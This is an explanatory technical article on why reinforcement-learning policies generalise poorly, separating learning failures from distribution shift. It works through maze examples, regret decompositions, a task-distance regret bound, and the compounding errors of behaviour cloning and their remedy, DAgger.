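# Distribution shift and learning failure as causes of poor generalisation in reinforcement learning

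## What does a reinforcement-learning policy learn, and how is it scored?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers have used the method to play board games and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models. Agents often do well on the tasks they practised and badly on tasks that differ only slightly. Researchers documented this problem many times in the late 2010s, and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence*, still counts it among the limits on the method's use in the real world.

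An agent can score badly on a new task for two reasons. It may never have learned the task, in which case it would also do badly on the training version. Or it may have learned to act well in the situations it trained on, and then faced different ones. These problems need different fixes, and an engineer who confuses them can waste a lot of computing time on the wrong one.

### A small maze

In one example, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a five-by-five grid and the goal is in the top-right. One corridor runs along the bottom row and then up the right-hand column to the goal, eight moves in all. Another runs up the left-hand column from the start to a dead end. Walls fill every other cell except the middle one, which is empty but enclosed by walls, so the agent can never reach it.

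The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the agent's cell. An action is a move to a neighbouring cell. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, which is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. An episode is one attempt, from the start until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, and in current work it is usually a neural network.

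The agent often receives an observation that shows only part of the state. For example, if it sees only its own cell and the eight around it, the third and fourth cells of the left-hand column look the same. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a textbook-length overview, describes an agent that keeps an internal state, updates it with each observation and feeds it to the policy. When the observation reveals the whole state, the agent doesn't need to keep this internal state, and the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP).

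Researchers score an episode by its return, the sum of its rewards. Usually they discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects its reward on the eighth move and gets a return of $0.9^7$, about 0.48. An agent that explores the dead end first needs sixteen moves and gets about 0.21. A value function estimates the expected return from a given state, or from taking a given action in that state. For a policy that always heads for the goal, the value of the start cell is 0.48 and the value of the cell just below the goal is 1.

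Training adjusts the network's weights only to increase the expected return. The reward constrains the policy only through the states that come up in training. The network's outputs for other states depend on how the learned weights generalise to them.

### The agent makes its own training data

A person who trains an image classifier has a pile of labelled photographs, and the classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Reinforcement learning does not work like this. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from recorded data, write the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions as

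$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\pi$ is the policy. The environment determines $d_0$ and $T$. The product includes a factor of $\pi$ at every step, so changing the policy changes the distribution over states. Levine and colleagues write this distribution as $d^\pi(s)$ and call it the state visitation frequency.

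In the maze, an untrained policy that moves at random spends many of its steps in the left-hand corridor. As training goes on, the policy turns right more reliably, and the left-hand corridor almost disappears from the data. The agent ends up with a lot of recent practice on nine cells and very little on the other four it can reach, which is a problem only if it is placed in one of those four.

### One game, many levels

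A single maze cannot show whether an agent has learned to solve mazes, so researchers need a family of tasks, which they usually formalise as a contextual Markov decision process (MDP). An ordinary MDP consists of states, actions, a reward function, a transition rule and a distribution over starting states. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) add a context $c$, which can alter everything except the actions. The context is like the seed that a level generator turns into a level. It stays the same throughout an episode but may change between episodes, and the agent may or may not observe it. Seed 1 might produce the maze above and seed 2 a maze with different walls, and the whole collection of mazes is one contextual MDP.

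A researcher can split levels the way a statistician splits data, training the policy on a set of contexts $C_{train}$ and measuring its return on a test set $C_{test}$ with no further learning. Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels, is the standard example. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) recommended training on 500 levels per game in the hard setting and 200 in the easy one, and testing on the full range of levels.

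Test levels can come from the same generator as the training levels or from a different source, as when a robot trains in a simulator and then works in a real building. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) test both cases in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*. They draw three non-overlapping sets of 20 contexts, one each for training, interpolation and extrapolation.

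The generalisation gap is the difference between the two scores. In the notation of Kirk and colleagues, where $R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C})$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ over the contexts in $C$,

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{train}}) - R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{test}})$$

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on random mazes between 3 and 25 cells wide. The agent saw a nine-by-nine patch around itself and had 500 steps to reach the goal. Training and test mazes came from the same generator, and only the number of training mazes varied.

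| Training mazes | Score on training mazes | Score on new mazes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 | 24.0 |
| 8,000 | 98.5 | 83.3 | 15.1 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.9 |
| 256,000 | 99.0 | 99.2 | −0.2 |

Even with a thousand training mazes, the gap was 24 points. The same problem occurs in newer work on simulated robots. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that return in training can far exceed return on unseen environments because the training set is small, even when both sets come from one distribution.

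The table also shows that the agents trained on 1,000 mazes scored lower on their own training mazes than the agents trained on 64,000 did on theirs, which the gap alone would hide. In supervised learning, a bigger training set usually makes the training score worse. Cobbe and colleagues saw the reverse in several games and attributed it to the mix of easy and hard levels acting as a curriculum. So the 1,000-maze agents had some trouble learning their training mazes, as well as a lot of trouble with new ones.

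A small gap between training and test scores also means little by itself. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, since it performs equally badly everywhere. In some Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues found a small gap only because both scores were poor. The test levels may also be easier than the training levels or give rewards on a different scale, either of which would distort the gap. Kirk and colleagues recommend using the test score as the main measure and reporting the gap alongside it.

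### What the early benchmarks could not show

For most of the 2010s, nobody computed the gap between training and test performance on the field's best-known benchmarks. Researchers trained an agent on an Atari game, or on a simulated walking robot in the physics engine MuJoCo, and then reported its score in the same environment. When the training and test environments are identical, the gap is zero by definition, whatever the agent has learned. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) described judging algorithms by training performance alone as common practice.

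An agent can score well on this kind of test without responding to what is on the screen. A method called Brute searches for a good fixed sequence of button presses and never looks at the screen. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) note in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it once beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Evaluators responded by adding randomness, for instance by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. This defeats a memorised sequence of presses but is much less effective against a network that has memorised levels.

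Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels of their own maze game, in which the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. Training reward reached the optimum in every case, but test reward ranged from good to very poor. They then flipped the sign of each object's reward at random in the training levels. With a flip probability of one half, an object's appearance gives no information about whether to collect it, so no policy can do well on new levels except by luck. The agents still reached near-optimal training reward on the smaller training sets. Random starting positions and repeated actions did not reliably prevent or detect this overfitting.

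The Procgen team, Cobbe and colleagues, imitated the Atari set-up more directly. Their agents played a fixed sequence of levels, moving on to the next after each success and starting over after a failure. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, which looks like steady progress on a training curve. But when the team shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

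Testing a policy on held-out generated levels improves the measurement of generalisation, but it cannot detect overfitting to the generator itself. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents can overfit in this way, doing well on any level the generator produces and worse on levels from elsewhere.

### Distribution shift

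Distribution shift is a difference between training and test in the states, observations or dynamics. Statisticians use the narrower term covariate shift when the frequency of the inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. Suppose a tester starts the agent at the top of the left-hand corridor. The walls and the best move in each cell are the same as before, and only the mix of cells has changed, so this is covariate shift.

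Now suppose the tester reverses the controls, so that "left" moves the agent right. The agent has seen every cell before, but the actions it learned are now wrong. Benad and colleagues call this actuator inversion and built a benchmark around it. A policy with no memory and no information about the context must do badly under at least one of the two control settings, however much it trains on both.

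When diagnosing covariate shift, it matters a great deal whether the test states also occur in training. Let $d_{train}(s)$ and $d_{test}(s)$ be the frequencies of state $s$ in training and in the test. If $d_{train}(s)$ is above zero wherever $d_{test}(s)$ is, the test only changes the frequency of familiar states. The training data contain some information about each of them, and weighting each state by $d_{test}(s)/d_{train}(s)$ can in principle correct the mix. The left-hand corridor, for example, is rare in late training but not absent. If a tester instead drops the agent into the sealed cell in the middle, $d_{train}(s)$ is zero, so the ratio is undefined and no reweighting of the old data will help.

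With finite data, the boundary between states that can and cannot appear in training is less sharp than in the formula. A state that occurs in one episode in a million has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 episodes, so for the network it is practically the same as an impossible state. It is therefore more useful to define the training support as the states that had a non-negligible chance of appearing in training.

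A state outside the support does not always cause poor performance, either. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, Cobbe and colleagues trained some agents on 100 levels and others on a practically unlimited supply, from which each agent saw about two million. Every test level was new to both groups. With their smaller network, agents trained on 100 levels scored 99.5 in training and 66.8 on the test, while those trained on the larger supply scored 90.9 and 90.0. New levels resemble old ones, so an agent that has seen two million has probably seen one similar to any test level.

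### Three sources of training data

In online reinforcement learning, the agent repeatedly gathers data with its current policy and uses it to update the policy. Some algorithms use only the latest batch. Others, called off-policy, keep a buffer of experience from all earlier versions of the policy and learn from all of it. In both cases, if the policy comes to overrate an action, the agent will take that action and learn that the result is worse than predicted. Levine and colleagues describe this kind of trial and error as expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving or healthcare.

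In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm must find the best policy it can from a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states, without interacting with the environment. Another policy, called the behaviour policy, has collected the data. The learned policy can be much better than the behaviour policy. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) gives the example of a simulated robot that learns to run from the records of a policy that acted at random. But a better policy reaches different states, so improvement takes the agent away from its data. There is also a difficulty during training, which *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) treats as the central one. The algorithm has to estimate the value of actions missing from the dataset, and because it cannot try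 them, it tends to pick those it overestimates.

Behaviour cloning, which is simpler still, ignores rewards and trains the policy by supervised learning to copy the recorded action in each recorded state. The states and actions can come from different sources. *Offline Behavioral Data Selection* (2025) describes datasets in which mediocre policies visit the states and an expert then labels each one with the right action, which covers more states than the expert's own route would. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. If a more elaborate algorithm cannot beat it, the dataset may hold too little information for improvement, or the algorithm may be overfitting its value estimates. According to *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), a comparison of mice with trained agents, cloning is weak in states that are rare in the dataset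 or missing from it. Recordings of a person walking the eight-move route through the maze contain no step inside the left-hand corridor, so a policy cloned from them will output an action there without having been trained on which one to take.

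## What separates a learning failure from a failure under distribution shift?

A policy's regret on a task is the best expected return any policy could get on that task minus the policy's own expected return. Regret is a better measure of failure than the raw score, because a score of 60 may be poor in one game and close to the best possible in another.

A learning failure is high regret on the training tasks. In a shift failure, a policy does well in states inside the training support but has high regret in states outside it. An agent can have some of both problems, like those Cobbe and colleagues trained on 1,000 mazes. The best agents in that study scored 99 points. If that is roughly the highest achievable score, the 1,000-maze agents fell 7 points short on the mazes they had trained on and 31 points short on new ones, so only about 24 of the 31 points come from the mazes being new.

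### Where regret arises

Regret can be traced to individual decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected return from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the best expected return if the agent first takes action $a$. The difference $\Delta(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$ is the cost of choosing $a$ in $s$ and playing perfectly afterwards, and it is zero for a best action. Total regret is the discounted sum of these costs over the states that the policy itself visits:

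$$J^* - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Delta(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J^*$ is the best achievable. *Projected Distillation* (2026) proves the undiscounted version for episodes of $H$ decisions. On a single trajectory,

$$V^*(s_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - r_t - V^*(s_{t+1})\big]$$

because every intermediate $V^*$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the value at the end is zero. On average, each bracket equals $\Delta(s_t,a_t)$. The discounted version follows from the performance difference lemma, a result from Kakade and Langford (2002) that *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) restates with a proof.

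In the five-by-five maze, an agent that first walks up the dead end gets a return of 0.21 instead of 0.48, so its regret is 0.27. Going up from the start cell adds 0.09 of that regret, and the three further upward moves add 0.18. The walk back down adds none, because turning round is the best action at a dead end.

We can split the sum into the steps the agent takes inside the training support and those it takes outside. In a test, a large first part points to poor learning and a large second part to a shift. The split shows where mistakes happen but not why, since one wrong move in a familiar state can put the agent in an unfamiliar one, where it makes many more. The calculation also requires $V^*$, which researchers seldom know outside small mazes.

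What is achievable also depends on what the agent can observe. An agent that trains under both normal and reversed controls, with no hint about which it has, must guess its first move, and under one setting it will walk into the outer wall. The wasted move reduces its return by about 0.05. If we measure regret against the best policy for each setting separately, this loss looks like a small learning failure, although the agent may have learned everything it could.

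### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted states by which policies would visit them. On-policy states are those that the trained policy visits, from the usual starting states, with a probability above some small threshold $\alpha$. Off-policy states are those that a different policy would visit with a probability above $\alpha$, but the trained policy does not. All other valid states are unreachable. The table applies these categories to a policy that walks straight to the goal of the small maze.

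| States | Cells in the maze | Name for good performance there |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | The nine cells of the route | Repetition |
| Off-policy | The other four cells of the left-hand corridor | Interpolation |
| Unreachable | The sealed cell in the middle | Extrapolation |

An agent has high repetition performance if, in every on-policy state,

$$|\hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$$

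where $\hat{v}(s)$ is the agent's own estimate of the state's value, $v_\pi(s)$ is the return it really gets from there, and $v^*(s)$ is the best possible. Interpolation and extrapolation impose the same two conditions on action values, for every possible first action, so the agent also has to recover well from a bad move.

Only the second condition concerns regret. An agent that doubles every value estimate but still ranks the actions correctly will go straight to the goal with no regret, yet fail the first condition. A failure of repetition is therefore not always a learning failure. Witty and colleagues call repetition the weakest of the three capabilities, and it is the only one a test in the training environment can measure.

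The terms "interpolation" and "extrapolation" can mislead because other researchers use them differently. Suppose a robot trains with loads of 1 kg and 3 kg and then has to carry 2 kg. Benad and colleagues, who split their test contexts into interpolation and extrapolation, would presumably call this interpolation. By Witty and colleagues' definitions, good performance with the 2 kg load is extrapolation, because none of the robot's actions can change the load and the 2 kg states are therefore unreachable.

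Off-policy states make diagnosis difficult because some lie inside the training support and some outside. Suppose a maze has a left-hand corridor off the direct route. An agent that learned the maze by trial and error will have visited the corridor during training, but a policy cloned from recordings of the direct route will have no training data from it. The two policies may behave identically in ordinary play, so an evaluator who cannot see the training episodes cannot tell whether they included the corridor.

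This is one reason Witty and colleagues emphasise unreachable states. They imagine an agent that stores its values in a lookup table and visits every reachable state during training. It would pass the tests of repetition and interpolation with arbitrarily small errors, and only the extrapolation test would show that a lookup table cannot generalise. In their own experiments on a version of the Atari game Amidar, small changes to the game were enough to make trained agents fail.

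A reachable state may still be unlikely to come up in training. For example, a game might open with 20 choices between left and right, with each combination leading to a different room. Every room is reachable, because for each one some policy gets there every time. But a policy that chooses at random has about a one in a million chance per episode of reaching a particular room, so for practical purposes that room is outside the training support.

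### New levels from the same generator

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea of reachability from single states to whole test levels. They call a state reachable if some sequence of actions from a training start state has a non-zero probability of ending there. Any state an agent can get to from a reachable state is also reachable, so an agent that starts in the reachable set can never leave it by acting.

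They then distinguish reachable generalisation, where every test episode starts in a reachable state, from unreachable generalisation, where none does. A policy that acts optimally in every reachable state is certain to do well on reachable tests. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) concede in *Explore-Go* that this is barely generalisation, because a policy that had memorised the whole reachable set would also pass. On unreachable tests, the same optimal policy may do arbitrarily badly.

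Their main example is Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, where the agent has to walk to a goal. The positions of the doorways, the goal and the agent's start vary between levels. The agent can walk to another cell but cannot move a doorway or the goal, so a test level is reachable only if its doorways and goal match those of a single training level. In the 2023 paper, the researchers used this to build a matched pair of test sets. For the reachable set, they took each training level and changed only the agent's starting position and direction. For the unreachable set, they kept those new positions and the goals but replaced the doorway layouts with ones that never appeared in training.

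Suppose a generator places four doorways, each in one of six positions, and puts the goal in one of 50 cells. That makes 64,800 combinations. If we draw 200 training levels at random, they cover at most 200 combinations, so at least 99.7% of new levels from this generator are unreachable. The generator is the same in training and test, so the test is in-distribution in the usual sense, but nearly every test episode takes place entirely outside the training support.

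It is easy to miss this, because the phrase "training distribution" has two meanings. It can mean the generator that produced the levels, or it can mean the levels that the agent actually got. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, write the second as an average over the finite training set:

$$\hat{p}^{\,train}(s_0) = \frac{1}{|C^{train}|}\sum_{c \in C^{train}} \hat{p}(s_0 \mid c)$$

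A start state that isn't in any training level has probability zero under this formula, even if the generator is likely to produce it. The same thing happens in Procgen. For their *Explore-Go* experiments, Weltevrede and colleagues trained on 200 levels of each game, tested on 100 others, and treated all the test levels as unreachable because the range of possible levels is so large.

Failure on unseen levels from the training generator can fairly be called overfitting rather than a failure under distribution shift, just as a photograph isn't considered shifted merely because it was left out of the training set. In both kinds of failure, the policy acts badly in states it never had the chance to learn about, but the remedies differ. In the maze experiment of Cobbe and colleagues, training on more levels from the same generator closed the gap almost completely. If the test levels come from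 a different generator, more of the old levels may not help much.

### When the change is hidden

So far we have treated the walls and the goal as part of the state. Weltevrede and colleagues show that this is valid whenever the observation reveals everything that affects rewards and transitions. For example, if the agent sees a picture of the whole maze, we can treat all possible mazes as one large environment in which no path leads from one layout to another, and the level determines only where the agent starts.

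An agent with a narrower view can receive a familiar observation in an unfamiliar state. Cobbe and colleagues' agents saw only a nine-by-nine patch, so a new maze might consist largely of patches they had already seen. This can help if the right move in each patch is still the same, but it can hurt if a tester secretly swaps the controls, because the agent sees nothing unusual and confidently does the wrong thing. The state, which includes the control setting, is then outside the training support, but the agent's input is not. A detector that flags only unusual single observations would miss this failure at first.

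Researchers also disagree about what to call a shift. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the term is used for mismatches in trajectories, visited states and datasets without indicating what changed. They reserve it for cases where at least one of five components changes: the starting states, what the agent observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, the dynamics, or the reward. On their account, a policy that strays from a fixed dataset in an unchanged environment has a data-coverage problem. Under the definition given above, this is still a shift failure, because the policy has high regret outside its support whether or not the environment changed.

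The distinction Wibowo and colleagues draw matters for claims of robustness because an agent that copes with new colours may still fail when its motors slip. None of the studies they examined tested a change in the observation mechanism or in the execution of actions. Wibowo and colleagues also leave open how to work out which component has changed from the agent's data alone.

### A bound on test regret

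So far, a state has been either inside the support or outside it, but intuitively it should also matter how far outside it is. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) prove a bound that partly captures this effect of distance. They study teams of agents, such as warehouse robots, that learn from recorded data on several tasks and then face new ones, but the proof works just as well for one agent.

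Let $J_z(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ on task $z$, let $\pi_z^*$ be the best policy for that task, and let $d(z,z')$ be some measure of the distance between two tasks. The tasks share a state space, an action space and a distribution of starting states. There are two further assumptions:

- The trained policy $\pi_\theta$ has regret of at most $\varepsilon_{train}$ on every training task.
- For any policy $\pi$ and any two tasks, $|J_z(\pi) - J_{z'}(\pi)| \le L\,d(z,z')$. In words, a policy's return changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between tasks.

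Then the regret on a test task satisfies

$$J_{z_{test}}(\pi^*_{z_{test}}) - J_{z_{test}}(\pi_\theta) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{train} + 2L \cdot \min_{i} d(z_i, z_{test})$$

where the minimum runs over the training tasks $z_i$. The first term measures how badly the policy learned, and the second measures how poorly the training tasks cover the test task.

To prove it, write $z$ for the test task and $n$ for the nearest training task, and go to $n$ and back:

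$$J_z(\pi_z^*) - J_z(\pi_\theta) = \big[J_z(\pi_z^*) - J_n(\pi_z^*)\big] + \big[J_n(\pi_z^*) - J_n(\pi_\theta)\big] + \big[J_n(\pi_\theta) - J_z(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

The first and last brackets each compare one policy on two tasks, so each is at most $L\,d(n,z)$, which gives the factor of 2. The middle bracket evaluates $\pi_z^*$ on $n$, where $\pi_n^*$ is optimal, so it is at most the trained policy's regret on $n$, which is at most $\varepsilon_{train}$.

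The argument works for any training task, not just the nearest one, $n$. We can therefore compute a bound from each training task, using the policy's actual regret there, and keep the lowest. A more distant task can give a tighter bound than a nearby one that the agent never learned. With $L = 1$, for example, a training task at distance 0.05 on which the policy has a regret of 0.4 gives a bound of 0.5, while a task at distance 0.1 with a regret of 0.05 gives 0.25.

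### A worked example

Suppose the best return on every task is 1, the training error is 0.05, $L$ is 1 and the nearest training task is at distance 0.3 from the test task. An engineer can either train longer and halve the training error, or collect data on a new task at distance 0.05 from the test task.

| | Training error | Distance | Bound on test regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
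| Halve the training error | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| Add the closer task | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Adding the task is the much better choice here. This assumes that the policy learns the new task as well as it learned the old ones, which may not happen if the network has little spare capacity. But the training error would have to rise from 0.05 to 0.55 before adding the task made the bound worse.

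The advice is reversed if the training error is 0.5 and the nearest task is at distance 0.05, which gives a bound of 0.6. Halving the error lowers the bound to 0.35, while halving the distance lowers it only to 0.55.

### How far to trust the bound

The bound is an upper limit on regret, and it does not show how much each cause contributed to the actual regret. A policy with a test regret of 0.02 satisfies the limit of 0.65, and so does a policy with a regret of 0.6. A large second term is therefore not evidence that distribution shift caused a bad score.

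The bound also does not account for differences in how well policies generalise. The smoothness assumption has to hold for every policy, including one that has memorised its training tasks and one that has learned a general rule. If both have the same training error, they get the same bound. Hidaoui and colleagues note that a larger network can improve the bound only by reducing the training error. In practice, a better architecture might also improve performance on unfamiliar tasks, which the bound could not reflect.

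The distance is harder to choose than the worked example suggests. Hidaoui and colleagues propose one that looks for the state and action where two tasks differ most, in reward or in what happens next:

$$\max_{s,a}\Big[\,g(s,a) + \frac{\gamma R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\,h(s,a)\Big]$$

Here $g(s,a)$ is the absolute difference between the two tasks' rewards for action $a$ in state $s$, $h(s,a)$ is the total variation distance between their next-state distributions, and $R_{max}$ is the largest possible reward. Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With this choice the smoothness assumption always holds, and their argument gives $L = 1/(1-\gamma)$. But the resulting numbers can be too large to be useful. If the bottom corridor of the small maze has one extra wall, a move that used to succeed now leaves the agent where it was. For that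 move $h$ is 1, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the distance is 9, $L$ is 10 and the second term is 180, even though no return in this maze can exceed 1.

A coarser distance gives smaller numbers, but then smoothness can fail. Suppose the left-hand corridor also led to the goal, along the top row, and that one maze had a blocked cell on the upper route and another had one on the lower route. The mazes differ in 2 of 25 cells, so we might put the distance at 0.08. A policy that always takes the lower route gets 0.48 in the first maze and nothing in the second. $L$ would have to be about 6, which makes the second term 0.96, twice the largest regret possible. In a bigger maze, the same two cells would be a smaller fraction of the whole, so $L$ would have to be even larger. Hidaoui and colleagues warn that smoothness may fail for combinatorial families of tasks with abrupt structural changes. They cannot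 compute the true distance for their own tasks, so they use simple descriptions instead, such as the number of shelves and robots in a warehouse. Two warehouses with the same numbers but different layouts are then at distance zero.

The two mazes also show why the assumption has to cover the trained policy as well as the optimal one. An earlier paper, *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* (2021), proved that the optimal value function is smooth in a distance between tasks, again with the constant $1/(1-\gamma)$, and used this smoothness to bound the generalisation gap. But the optimal value at the start is 0.48 in both mazes, so comparing optimal values would not reveal that a policy trained on one maze fails completely in the other.

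Finally, the distance compares only rewards and transitions, so it is zero when only the starting state changes, as when a tester puts the agent in the dead-end corridor. The theorem does not apply in this case, because it assumes a common distribution of starting states. Hidaoui and colleagues suggest adding the total variation distance between the two start distributions to $d$. But that term is 1, its maximum, for any two different fixed starting cells, so it cannot distinguish a start one step off the usual route from one deep in a corridor that the agent has never seen.

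## How does a trained policy come to meet unfamiliar states?

A policy can leave its training support by making a mistake, even if the environment hasn't changed. This can also happen when an episode starts in a new state, or when actions have different effects or observations correspond to states differently than in training. The theory is most developed for mistakes, mainly because of work on behaviour cloning.

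### The policy's own mistakes

Suppose a policy cloned from recordings of the eight-move route nearly always copies the expert, but occasionally goes up from the start cell into the left-hand corridor, where it has no training data. If the network's output there is also "up", the agent walks to the dead end and pushes against the wall until time runs out, so one wrong choice in a familiar state makes it fail the whole episode.

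Researchers call this compounding error. A test on held-out recordings will not reveal it, because those recordings follow the route too. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, trace the observation back to Pomerleau's 1989 work on self-driving. In their example, a car receives its previous action as an input. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so "repeat the last action" predicts the recordings very well, but a car that follows this rule goes on braking once it brakes by mistake.

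How much can this cost? Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, count costs instead of rewards, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each of $T$ steps. Let $\epsilon$ be the clone's average error rate in the states that the expert visits. Then the clone $\hat\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\hat\pi) \le \mathrm{Cost}(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

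One factor of $T$ arises because the clone can make a mistake at any of $T$ steps, so the probability that it ever departs from the expert's choices is at most $T\epsilon$. The other arises because a mistake can affect the rest of the episode, whose total cost can exceed the expert's by at most $T$. Multiplying $T\epsilon$ by $T$ gives the bound.

The table shows this calculation for $T = 100$. In the middle two rows, the agent never recovers from a mistake, so it incurs a cost of 1 at that step and every later one. In the last row, each mistake costs 1 and the agent immediately returns to the expert's route.

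| Extra cost over 100 steps | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, $T^2\epsilon$ | 100 | 1 |
| Fatal mistakes, all on the first step | 100 | 1 |
| Fatal mistakes, equally likely at every step | 37 | 0.50 |
| Harmless mistakes, $T\epsilon$ | 1 | 0.01 |

A policy's total loss over 100 steps cannot exceed 100, so at $\epsilon = 0.01$ the bound is vacuous. In general, this happens once $\epsilon$ reaches $1/T$. An engineer who measures 99% accuracy on held-out recordings has no guarantee for a 100-step task, and would need about 99.99% for the bound to be much use.

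A clone can reach this bound, though. If it always errs on the first step and never recovers, it loses all 100 steps, even if it would act correctly in the other 99 states of the expert's route and so has an average accuracy of 99%. With the same accuracy spread evenly over the states, and still no recovery, the expected cost is $\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big)$, or about 37. If the agent can recover at once, the expected cost is 1. So we can infer very little from the error rate on the expert's states until we know where the errors fall and what happens after them.

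### Training on the learner's own states

Ross and his co-authors proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The engineer runs an ordinary clone and asks the expert for the right action in every state the clone visited, including those it reached by mistake. The engineer then adds these labelled states to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats the process. In the maze, the first clone wanders up the left-hand corridor, the expert labels those cells "down", and the next policy has training data for them.

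If a policy has error rate $\epsilon$ on the states that it visits itself, then

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\hat\pi) \le \mathrm{Cost}(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The proof hands control from the learner to the expert one step later each time and adds up the differences, much like the step-by-step sum for regret. Each handover adds at most $u$ times the probability of a wrong action, and there are $T$ of them.

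Suppose every step in the maze costs 1 until the agent reaches the goal. A wrong move into the corridor wastes two steps, one up and one back, so $u$ is 2. With $T = 100$, the bound is 2 for an error rate of 0.01 and 0.02 for an error rate of 0.0001. But if the first cell of the corridor were a pit with no way out, $u$ would be close to $T$, and the bound would be about $T^2\epsilon$ again. Ross and colleagues likewise note that the bound grows linearly with $T$ only when the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps.

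The error rate $\epsilon$ is measured on the expert's states in one bound and on the learner's states in the other, so the bounds should not be compared as if the two rates were equal. DAgger can make the error on the learner's states small only if the architecture can represent a policy that copies the expert well on the whole aggregated dataset. If it can't, the engineer has exchanged a shift failure for a learning failure. The full guarantee also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally lack, and a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$.

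DAgger still did well in the original experiments. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a linear controller learned to steer from the screen image by copying a person driving around a track floating in space. When the controller was trained only on human driving, extra laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. DAgger added about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds its controller never fell off.

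In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings did not show what to do right up against one. The clone often got stuck there, and more recordings did not help. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but DAgger then added the planner's labels for those positions to the training data, and later policies learned to get out. They travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250.

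The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where a classifier reads a word one letter at a time and uses its previous guess as an input. With ordinary training it got 83.6% of letters right, and with DAgger 85.5%. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, since the image of the next letter stays the same.

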